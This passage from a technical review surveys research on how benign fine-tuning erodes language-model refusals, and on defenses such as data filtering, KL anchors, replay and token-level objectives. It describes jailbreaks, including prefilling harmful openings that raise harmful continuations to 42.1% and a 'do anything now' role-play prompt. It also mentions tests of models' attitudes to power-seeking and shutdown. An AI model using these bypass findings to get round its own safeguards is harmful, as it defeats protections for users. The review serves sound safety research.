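| 3,000 at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 3,000 with gradients near the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with large gradients were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the example's answer is a word or two but the model would have written a paragraph. They contain nothing harmful, so a filter for harmful content would not remove them.

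Bach and colleagues then trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Keeping only the fifth of each batch with mid-sized gradients reduced harmful answers, averaged over the four stages, from 36.7% to 10.2% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% on Qwen3-4B. Keeping a random fifth reduced them to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, so training on less data accounts for about a fifth of the improvement on Qwen2.5-7B and almost half on the other two models. Capping the size of each update, without removing any examples, reduced harmful answers on Qwen2.5-7B only to 31.2%. The filter increases computation by about 51%. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better, but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

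Leaving out the most damaging examples can make fine-tuning safer, but training on the rest can still do serious damage. Guo and colleagues looked at the direction of the gradients instead of their size, and picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. On the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, this reduced harmful answers to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. Under a second ranking method, the 100 least conflicting examples did slightly more damage than 100 random ones to one of the three Llama versions. In every case, more than half of the responses were harmful.

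### Treating refusal as an earlier task

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) applied continual learning methods, which are designed to train a network on new tasks without losing earlier ones, to refusals. They treated safety as the first task and the customer's data as the second. They trained a base Llama-2-7B model on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or writing code. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, averaged over three sets of requests.

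| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Dark experience replay stores some of the original safety examples and the scores that the safe model gave to each possible next token. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the new model's scores on those examples close to the stored ones. The store held only 250 examples for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code. Like behavioral cloning in the robot task, the method anchors the model on stored situations that the new training doesn't cover. It lowered performance on the new tasks by at most three points.

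But dark experience replay also made models refuse more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In a related test in which a tenth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, models trained with it refused 9% to 16% of these requests, while models with no anchor refused about 1%.

Learning without forgetting uses no safety examples. It penalizes changes in the model's last internal state on the customer's own data, which was enough to protect refusals of requests that the data never contained. Not every anchor on harmless data protects refusals this way. In the four-task sequence, Bach and colleagues also tried a KL penalty towards the original chat model. The rate of harmful answers was 33.5% with the penalty and 36.7% without it on Qwen2.5-7B, 43.6% and 44.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 17.8% and 16.6% on Qwen3-4B. A stronger penalty might have worked better.

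How thoroughly a model first learned to refuse may matter more than the new data. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, mathematics was the most damaging task, at 66.0%. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same problems without an anchor, and its rate of harmful answers rose only from 1.5% to 3.3%. Both models were built from the same base model, but Meta's chat version had been through several rounds of reinforcement learning on safety. The test requests and training settings also differed, so the original safety training can't explain the whole gap.

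### The first few tokens

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, so training can bring the product close to zero just by making the opening unlikely. A model that almost never starts with "Sure, here is" can pass ordinary tests even if it would readily continue from there.

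Neither of the usual training methods teaches a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful response and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces the beginning of a harmful answer, so it is never rewarded for stopping.

Several tests support this account. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama-2-7B model, which has no safety training, answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording, when the researchers started its response with a refusal. The KL divergence between the chat and base models was much higher on the first few tokens of harmful answers than on later tokens. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens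 of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time.

During fine-tuning, the early tokens also had the largest gradients, and their probabilities moved furthest from the original model's. The main measurements come from training on harmful data, so they are less direct evidence about harmless data. But the short-answer examples that Bach and colleagues found so damaging fit the pattern, because an answer of one or two words teaches the model almost nothing except how to begin.

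In *Rethinking Deep Alignment*, Bach and colleagues propose a reason why the training signal is concentrated at the start of a response. Every later token depends on the early ones, so the weights that produce the opening get a signal from many terms of the training loss, while the last tokens contribute only their own terms. To find where safety training was incomplete, the researchers looked for tokens that the base model favored more than the safety-trained model did. When they supplied a harmful opening, suppressing these tokens during generation reduced harmful continuations from 47.5% to 0.2%. Most of the tokens were punctuation and formatting rather than dangerous words. They were more common near the start of the response than later, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mark undertrained positions. The count also compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model,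 so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

If shallow training causes the fragility, deeper training should reduce it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a response starts harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turns into a refusal. This training lowered the rate of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first five tokens of the response were supplied. Bach and colleagues later compared this kind of training with their own method by fine-tuning the resulting models on Dolly. Their harmfulness measure was then 4.4 with either method and 21.4 for the ordinary chat model. On Qwen2.5-7B, their method reduced the figure only from 24.7 to 13.8.

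*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) gives further evidence that safety training doesn't have to be shallow. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as a standard method. The difference persisted well into the response, with average suppression between positions 20 and 100 of 9.0 for staged training and 3.3 for the standard method.

If fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly by changing the first few tokens of a response, restoring those tokens should prevent most harmful answers. Guo and colleagues tested this by starting each response with "I'm sorry". In the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, this opening reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning from 59.6% to 2.1%, as the account predicts. In the version with 256 examples, it reduced them only from 85.7% to 34.9%, so in that model, at least, a good part of the damage lay beyond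 the first few tokens.

### An anchor on the opening

The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues also tests the account from the other side, by protecting the opening during fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning maximizes the log-probability of each token in the example answers. The researchers replaced it with

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[-\sum_{t}\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

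Here x is a request from the fine-tuning data D, y_t is the token at position t of the example answer, and y_{<t} is all the tokens before it. As before, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_θ is the model in training. The reference, π_aligned, is the original chat model. Each position t has its own strength, β_t.

The effect is easier to see in the gradient. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for each token multiplied by a weight

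$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}},\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so r is 1, the weight is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If a token later becomes ten times as likely as in the original model, the weight with β = 2 is 2/101, or about 0.02, and the example has almost no further influence on that token. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth and 0.1 for all the others, so the model could change freely except in its opening words.

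The table shows results for three ordinary tasks: summarizing conversations (SAMSum), writing database queries (SQL) and mathematics (GSM8K). The first three columns of figures give the percentage of harmful answers to the 330 requests. The last two give the score on the new task.

| Model and task | Harmful, before | Harmful, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful, with the anchor | Task score, ordinary | Task score, with the anchor |
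|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SAMSum | 1.5 | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SQL | 1.5 | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, SAMSum | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 51.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, SQL | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 99.2 | 98.6 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B, GSM8K | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

On Llama, the anchor prevented most of the drop in refusals on the two tasks where the drop was large without it. On the mathematics task, it prevented a very small drop but lowered accuracy by four points. Gemma, an open model from Google, kept nearly all of its refusals without the anchor, so its results on harmless data provide little evidence about the anchor's effect.

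The objective compares the two models only on the harmless training data, yet it preserves refusals of harmful requests. As with kickstarting in NetHack, an anchor limited to the situations that training reaches can be enough to preserve earlier behavior. This may work here because the way a model opens its answers carries over from one request to another. A model that learns to begin answers in a new way, whatever the request, will also begin its answers to harmful requests that way, and the anchor limits that change.

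These experiments compare fine-tuning with and without the anchor, but none removes the anchor partway through and continues training on the same data. The first-few-tokens account gives some reason to expect the protection would not last. The anchor keeps the model from fully learning how responses in the new data begin, so those opening tokens would still have large gradients once fine-tuning continued without it.

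### Recognizing harm without refusing

After fine-tuning, a model may still recognize a harmful request but no longer refuse it. Guo and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model what harmful content is, and that safety training links this recognition to refusal. Fine-tuning then disturbs the link, which runs through the last layers, while the recognition survives.

The researchers decoded the model's internal state after each layer as if it were the final one, and compared the scores of words that begin a refusal with those of words that begin a compliant answer. In the safe Llama model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher. So the tendency to refuse was still there, but a stronger tendency to comply outweighed it.

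Guo and colleagues also copied internal states from the safe model into the fine-tuned one as both processed the same request. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the failure, but the inference is weak. The state after the final layer feeds directly into the step that scores the next token, so copying it would restore close to 100% of the preference wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

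A more informative measurement is how sensitive refusals are to small changes in each layer's weights. After fine-tuning, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, while the same measure for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. Refusal sensitivity fell in the middle layers. The location of the increase supports the routing account, but its size is harder to interpret because the measure is built from gradients on refusals, which tend to grow when refusals become less likely for any reason.

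Refusals also came back quickly. Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. One would expect this if most of the mechanism behind refusals were still intact, but confirming it would require knowing how many examples a model with no safety training needs to reach 0%. The partial recovery after "I'm sorry" is weaker evidence for surviving safety training, since Qi and colleagues found that starting the answer with a refusal also makes a base model mostly harmless. A model trained on enough text can predict how a refusal usually continues, even without safety training.

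*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing, since a model can apparently register that it is writing something harmful and still continue. The researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of responses and examined the model's internal state at that point. Harmful and harmless responses were easy to tell apart from this state, and became easier to tell apart as the response went on.

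The clearest evidence against the routing account would be a fine-tuned model whose internal states no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Long fine-tuning is most likely to produce one. With LoRA, which changes the model less, the released Llama gave harmful answers to 2.4% of requests after training on 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues suggest that small amounts of data disturb the route, while larger amounts cause more general forgetting.

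### Curvature

The remaining explanation concerns the path training takes through the space of weights. Refusals seem to be sensitive to changes in relatively few directions. If 1,000 directions out of seven billion were sensitive, only about one part in seven million of a random update's squared length would fall along them. By this reasoning, fine-tuning on mathematics should be nearly harmless.

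Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can start out safely and still bend into the sensitive directions. They measure damage as the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on safety requests, with the original first. For a small change Δθ in the weights, this is approximately

$$\Delta u\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$$

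where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how strongly the model's responses react to changes in each direction. Their argument needs three conditions. F must be large in only a few directions, the first fine-tuning step must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss must turn later steps towards them.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let a be a weight that matters for the new task and b one that initially matters only for refusals. Both start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −a − cab. At the start, changing b has no effect on the loss, so training changes only a, which grows roughly in proportion to the training time t. Once a is above zero, increasing b also lowers the loss, at a rate of ca, so b grows too, to about ct²/2. If the damage to refusals is λb²/2, where λ is their sensitivity to b, then the damage is about λc²t⁴/8, and doubling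 the training time multiplies it by 16. Refusals can therefore look stable for a while and then collapse, even though no single training step is unusual.

Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if the three conditions hold, but the proof doesn't show that they hold in real models. Their experiments on two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, confirm the first condition, since F was large in only a few directions. They then computed ΔθᵀFΔθ using compressed versions of F and the actual weight changes. When all the weights were trained, this overlap score was generally higher for datasets that did more damage. It did not identify an unusually damaging subset of Alpaca, and with LoRA it showed no clear relationship to harmfulness.

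The overlap score supports the idea of sensitive directions, but it doesn't test whether the training path bends toward them. It uses the total change in the weights, so it would be just as high if training had moved the weights in those directions from the first step. Measuring the curvature took too much compute. The score also requires a finished fine-tuning run, so a developer can use it to detect a problem before release but not before training.

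Fine-tuning on harmless data does not always damage refusals in practice. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or 100 mathematics problems. Training all weights on the mathematics problems raised its score only to 1.38, but raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 1.24 to 3.42. This is consistent with the theory if the curvature differs between the two models, but that is only a guess without a measurement of the curvature.

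Measuring how the damage grows over time would be a better test. If fine-tuning pushes the model into the sensitive directions from the start, damage should at first grow with the square of training time. If curvature carries the model there, damage should at first grow with the fourth power. Frequent measurements early in a run could distinguish the two, but Springer and colleagues compared datasets after training. The theory also predicts that a defense which identifies the sensitive directions once and blocks movement along them will fail as training continues and those directions shift. If such a defense worked as well over a long run as one that kept recomputing the directions, the case for curvature would be much weaker.

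## Varying the strength of the penalty during fine-tuning

The KL penalty that Bach and colleagues added to their four-task sequence barely affected refusals, but they may have set it too low. Testing this would require comparing runs that differ only in β. Fine-tuning can also change behaviors other than refusals, and a penalty may protect some better than others.

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at both questions in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four small chat models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B) on either math or programming problems. Some runs used SFT on written solutions, and others used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts each problem and a program marks its answer. Before and after training, they tested 15 aspects of behavior, including refusals, resistance to jailbreaks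 (prompts designed to get around refusals), truthfulness, flattery, social bias, following instructions, and stated attitudes to power and being shut down.

An ordinary significance test can't show that a behavior stayed the same, because a test on a small sample may miss a real change. Elcock and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test with a margin of five percentage points. It combines two one-sided tests, one for a fall of five points or more and one for a rise of that size. If the data rule out both, the behavior counts as equivalent. Otherwise it counts as shifted or, if the data are inconclusive, as indeterminate.

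Suppose a model refuses 80% of requests before training and 78% after. With 10,000 requests, the margin of error on that drop is about one point and the behavior counts as equivalent, but with 250 requests the margin is about seven points and the result is indeterminate. Both of the study's hallucination tests had only 250 questions, so some indeterminate results may reflect test size more than any change in the model.

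Four models and 15 aspects make 60 pairs, each averaged over the two training tasks.

| Method | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18 | 32 | 10 | 4.96 points |
| RLVR | 3 | 47 | 10 | 1.53 points |

Under SFT, 28 pairs improved, 30 got worse and two did not change. The changes ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points, and the largest were in safety and attitudes to human control. Averaging across sub-tests hides some of the change, as the mean absolute change on individual sub-tests was 8.76 points. The three pairs that shifted under RLVR all came from Llama-3.1-8B, which resisted jailbreaks better and endorsed fewer stereotypes but hallucinated more.

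The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. According to the study's appendix, the RLVR runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.005 and the SFT runs in the table had none, but the RLVR runs also used a learning rate two to four times lower. Reinforcement learning also tends to stay close to its starting model even without a penalty, so the gap is weak evidence of what the anchor contributed.

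Stopping SFT early would not have avoided the drift. During mathematics training, Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had already fallen by 7.39 points at the first checkpoint, and by 11.83 at the end. Flattery increased early on and then partly subsided in one of the runs, but the model's internal activity kept moving away from the original. Similarly, the robot arm regained its success rate on the wall stage without returning to its old movements.

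### Raising β

To test the penalty itself, Elcock and colleagues repeated the SFT runs on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B with the loss

$$L(\theta)=L_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

where x is a problem from the training data and the reference is the original chat model. They counted sub-tests separately, which gives 112 comparisons over the two models and two tasks. The averages below are therefore not comparable with those for the 60 pairs.

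| β | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty halved the average drift, while the weakest reduced it by only 9% and left the number of shifted results almost unchanged. Each run used a single random seed, so the 9% reduction could be due to chance.

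A calculation for a single choice shows why a weak penalty may do so little. Suppose the original model uses one opening for 99% of its answers and another for 1%, while the training examples always use the rarer one. Minimizing the loss above gives the rarer opening a probability of almost 100% at β = 0.05, 99.6% at β = 0.10 and about 45% at β = 0.50. As in the refusal example under a reward, the protection is negligible over a wide range of β and then increases quickly.

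The penalty depends only on how far the model moves, so it also suppresses improvements. In the sweep, some of the beneficial changes from SFT shrank as β increased. Halving the drift keeps the model closer to the original but doesn't make it twice as safe, because about half of the changes in the first comparison were improvements. Staying close to the original helps only where the original behaved better.

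The internal changes followed a similar pattern. For each of seven concepts, Elcock and colleagues recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of contrasting texts, such as power-seeking and neutral choices. They measured the distance between the two groups' averages before and after training. SFT reduced this distance for several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while RLVR mostly preserved it. In Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original value at β = 0.05 and 92% with stronger penalties.

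Across trained checkpoints, changes in distance correlated with changes in behavior for all seven concepts, with absolute correlations from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlation was positive for refusal but negative for power-seeking, so a shrinking distance doesn't always indicate the same direction of change in behavior. The strength of these correlations is hard to judge because checkpoints from the same run are not independent observations.

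### A penalty that seems to backfire

In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) compared six ways of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, including ordinary SFT and training with a KL penalty. They stopped training at budgets from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens and tested the models on harmful requests with five kinds of jailbreak. They write that vulnerability is similar under all six methods at small budgets, and grows more slowly with the penalty than with SFT at large ones. But their table of average attack success, in percent, differs from this description.

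| Training data | SFT | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.5 ± 1.6 |
| Engineering questions | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.0 ± 1.7 |
| Legal reasoning | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.0 ± 1.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4 ± 1.7 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On mathematics, the penalized models were the most vulnerable of the six groups, and their margins of error don't overlap with those for SFT. On the other three datasets, the penalty made no clear difference.

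The text and the table measure slightly different things. The text relies on curves that show vulnerability at each budget, and the main figure covers only one jailbreak, which tells the model to play a character that can "do anything now". The table averages over all five jailbreaks and all budgets. The penalty could therefore slow the growth of vulnerability to one jailbreak and still give a higher average vulnerability overall. But if both methods had started equally vulnerable and vulnerability had grown more slowly with the penalty on every jailbreak, the average with the penalty would have been lower. So the text's description can't hold for all five. The text also describes SFT as one of the more vulnerable methods, although the table ranks it second safest on mathematics.

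The penalty may also have been too weak to have much effect. Vennemeyer and colleagues set β to 0.001, a fiftieth of the lowest value in the sweep by Elcock and colleagues. At that value, entirely abandoning the usual opening in the two-opening example would add less than 0.005 to the loss. If the penalty was too weak, the penalized and ordinary runs were nearly the same experiment, and the three-point gap on mathematics mainly reflects variation between runs.

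A negligible penalty doesn't easily explain the personality results. Models trained with SFT on 400,000 tokens or more agreed more often with statements typical of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, while models trained with the penalty showed no measurable increase at any token budget. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimizes, which would reward the model for moving away from the reference. This is probably a notation error, since the personality scores stayed stable with the penalty. The experiment used only one very small β, so it can't show how a stronger penalty would affect jailbreaks.

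### Which prompts the penalty covers

In their sweep, Elcock and colleagues computed the penalty on the mathematics and programming problems used for training. The penalty did not measure changes in the model's answers to harmful requests, so it could preserve those answers only indirectly, through the shared weights. Developers can instead compute the penalty on prompts where they want to preserve the old behavior.

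A penalty computed on the training data is especially limited when some of that data is harmful. Wang, Shi and colleagues (*Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to classify news articles by topic, with harmful requests and answers making up a tenth of the examples. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attack success rose from 7% to 95% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 73% with a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary. Accuracy on the news task was 89.3% with the penalty and 89.9% without it.

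Wang and colleagues argue that a penalty with the same weight for every token tends to be either too weak to protect refusals or so strong that it interferes with the new task. The original model can also be a poor guide to refusing on harmful examples, because the penalty compares the two models' predictions as they continue a harmful answer, and by then the original model may no longer be inclined to refuse. For example, Llama-2-7B-Chat often continued a harmful answer once Qi and colleagues had supplied the first few tokens.

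Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, computed the penalty on a separate set of safety prompts instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{align}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{align}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

This is forward KL, which heavily penalizes the model for losing a refusal it usually gave before. They trained Gemma-3-4B to classify film reviews, again with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 51.0% of test requests. With the penalty on just ten safety prompts, the figure was 4.6%, and with 20 to 200 prompts it stayed between 3.5% and 3.9%.

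Replacing the penalty with ordinary training on ten safe answers left the rate at 31.5%. As in distillation, the reference supplies probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so each prompt carries more information than an example answer. The penalty requires running the reference model, and in one comparison it used nearly twice as much memory-time as training on safe answers.

The strength of this penalty mattered little. When Yi and colleagues raised its weight from 0.5 to 100, harmful answers fell from 4.4% to 3.4% and accuracy on film reviews fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. But their method also removes any part of a task update that directly opposes the safety gradient, which may explain why the weight had so little effect. They didn't try the same penalty on the film reviews, so we can't tell from these results how much of the protection came from the choice of prompts.

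Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, provide evidence from training data that wasn't deliberately harmful. The model was OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, the new task was medical exam questions, and the protected tests covered social bias and truthfulness. Their own method, which has no penalty, selects training examples that should improve the new task without moving the model's weights in directions that matter for the protected behavior. For comparison, they added a KL penalty on prompts from the protected tests to two existing selection methods, LESS and Prismatic. They tried penalty strengths of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and chose the one with the best balance on validation data.

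| Selection method | Penalty weight | Change on medical questions | Change on protected tests | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIR | None | +3.59 | −8.10 | 4.21 |
| SAFE-DRIFT | None | +3.36 | −3.50 | 4.00 |
| LESS | 0.1 | +2.08 | +0.73 | 1.97 |
| Prismatic | 1 | +2.99 | +0.89 | 1.53 |

The two penalized methods preserved the protected behavior better than SAFE-DRIFT did, and Prismatic lost little on the medical questions. Selection alone doesn't explain Prismatic's result, because in separate runs without the penalty it lost 8.0 points on truthfulness and 7.1 on the bias test.

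Jung and colleagues trained the model for emotional-support conversations and used grade-school mathematics as the protected behavior. Based on validation, they chose a penalty weight of zero for both methods. Training without a penalty had improved mathematics by six to eight points, so there was no loss to prevent. Even after choosing the prompts, one still has to decide whether the original behavior on them is worth keeping.

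They also tested replay, which mixes examples from the protected tests into the training data. In a programming task, increasing the share of these examples from 10% to 20% moved the model further from its original behavior on that kind of text under all three selection methods. This may be because the model had not generated the replayed text, so training on the text changed its behavior. A KL penalty and dark experience replay avoid this problem because both use the original model's predictions as the target.

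### Dropping the penalty after the first pass

All of these penalties stayed in place throughout training. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) also tested a penalty that they removed partway through. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up traits from a teacher's output even when the text doesn't mention them. For example, if a teacher instructed to love dragons writes solutions to math problems, a student trained on those solutions may become more likely to name dragons as its favorite animal, even if researchers first remove every solution that mentions dragons.

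The researchers first varied a constant penalty from 0.0001 to 10. As they lowered it from very strong values, mathematics scores recovered, and the unwanted preference increased mainly after those scores had begun to level off. A moderate penalty could therefore keep most of the useful learning and block much of the unwanted preference. Penalties that were strong in the first pass through the data and then faded or stopped gave a better balance than any constant one.

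The clearest figures come from a more visible trait, answering in French. A teacher model solved mathematics problems in French, and the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on its solutions for three passes. Yanagisawa and colleagues then asked the student general questions in English and counted how many answers were in French. Before training, 5.5% of its answers registered as French, and it solved 29.3% of the mathematics problems.

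| Penalty, with a maximum weight of 1 | Answers in French, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Full in the first pass, then fading to zero | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

When the penalty applied only in the first pass, the student trained for two more passes on the same French solutions with nothing in the loss to keep it answering in English. Without any penalty, over 90% of answers were in French within 100 steps, and the two later passes lasted up to 128 steps, so there was time for the same switch. If French had jumped to 90% when the penalty ended, it would have averaged above 60% over the whole run. The actual average was 7.3%, so French made up at most about 11% of answers over the last two passes, assuming evenly spaced tests.

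So the habit of answering in English largely survived the removal of the penalty, even though the training data still discouraged it. This is surprising if openings protected by an anchor keep large gradients and change as soon as the anchor is removed. Yanagisawa and colleagues didn't identify the mechanism. The average could also hide a rise near the end, and the habit might have disappeared in a longer run.

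The average for the run with a penalty only in the last pass is limited evidence of the penalty's effect. Two passes without a penalty had already raised the average, so it would have been high even if the penalty had then eliminated French completely.

Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried to study misaligned behavior, but students didn't reliably learn it from the teacher's data. Their test of removal therefore covers preferences and language, not refusals or other safety behavior.

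## Reinforcement learning with no penalty

Reinforcement learning can leave much of a model's earlier behavior intact even when nothing in the objective refers to the earlier model. Elcock and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs suggested this, but they included a small KL penalty. Other researchers have left the penalty out. Most of their experiments compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and some compare it with and without the penalty. None trains a model with a penalty and then removes it, but most start from a finished chat model, so they show what happens to existing behavior in a new run with no penalty.

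### Less forgetting at equal skill

*RL's Razor* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. Reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. For SFT, larger models wrote the example solutions in mathematics and chemistry. Six benchmarks, on subjects such as general knowledge, truthfulness and programming, measured what the model forgot.

How much a model forgets depends on its training settings, so the researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and forgetting. As accuracy on the new task rose, the scores of the models trained by reinforcement learning barely changed on other tasks, while those of the SFT models fell. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops on other tasks. The two methods used overlapping ranges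 of learning rates, so slower training is unlikely to explain the difference.

A benchmark score can fall just because a model has picked up a new answer format, so the researchers also compared the models' internal activity on random Wikipedia paragraphs. Their similarity measure is 1 when the pattern of activity is unchanged. At similar accuracy on the new task, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

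Training many language models until they stop improving takes a lot of compute, so the researchers looked for the cause in a much smaller system, ParityMNIST. They trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For each digit image, the network could name any digit of the same parity, so "0" and "8" were as correct as "4" for a picture of a 4. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how well it still recognized clothing.

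The digit task has many perfect solutions. One version of SFT taught the network to answer "0" for every even digit and "1" for every odd one, and another taught it to answer "0" or "4" for even digits and "1" or "5" for odd ones. Reinforcement learning accepted any digit of the right kind. When the researchers plotted forgetting against KL(original ‖ trained), measured on the digit images, all the methods fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. The R² was 0.93 for reverse KL, about 0.5 for changes in internal activity, and 0.34 to 0.58 for the size of the weight changes, depending on how the researchers measured it. In the language models, the fit between KL and forgetting was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

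If distance from the original determines forgetting, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its examples come from the closest perfect policy. Suppose the original network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. The closest perfect policy drops the odd digits and raises each even digit to 20%. Its KL divergence from the original, with the new policy first, is log(0.20/0.18), or about 0.11. Always answering "0" is just as accurate, but its divergence is log(1/0.18), or about 1.71.

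The researchers computed this closest solution for every image and used it to label the training data. SFT on these labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off. In this small system, forgetting depended on which solution the network learned, and reinforcement learning protected old skills only by tending to find a nearby solution.

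### Why the path leads to a nearby solution

Dymetman noted that when β = 0, the objective no longer distinguishes between policies that all earn the top reward. *RL's Razor* proposes an explanation for which of them training reaches. At each step, the model samples answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. Discarding a policy's wrong answers leaves the perfect policy closest to it in reverse KL. Repeatedly fitting the model to its own filtered answers therefore leads to the perfect policy closest to the starting point, among those the model can represent.

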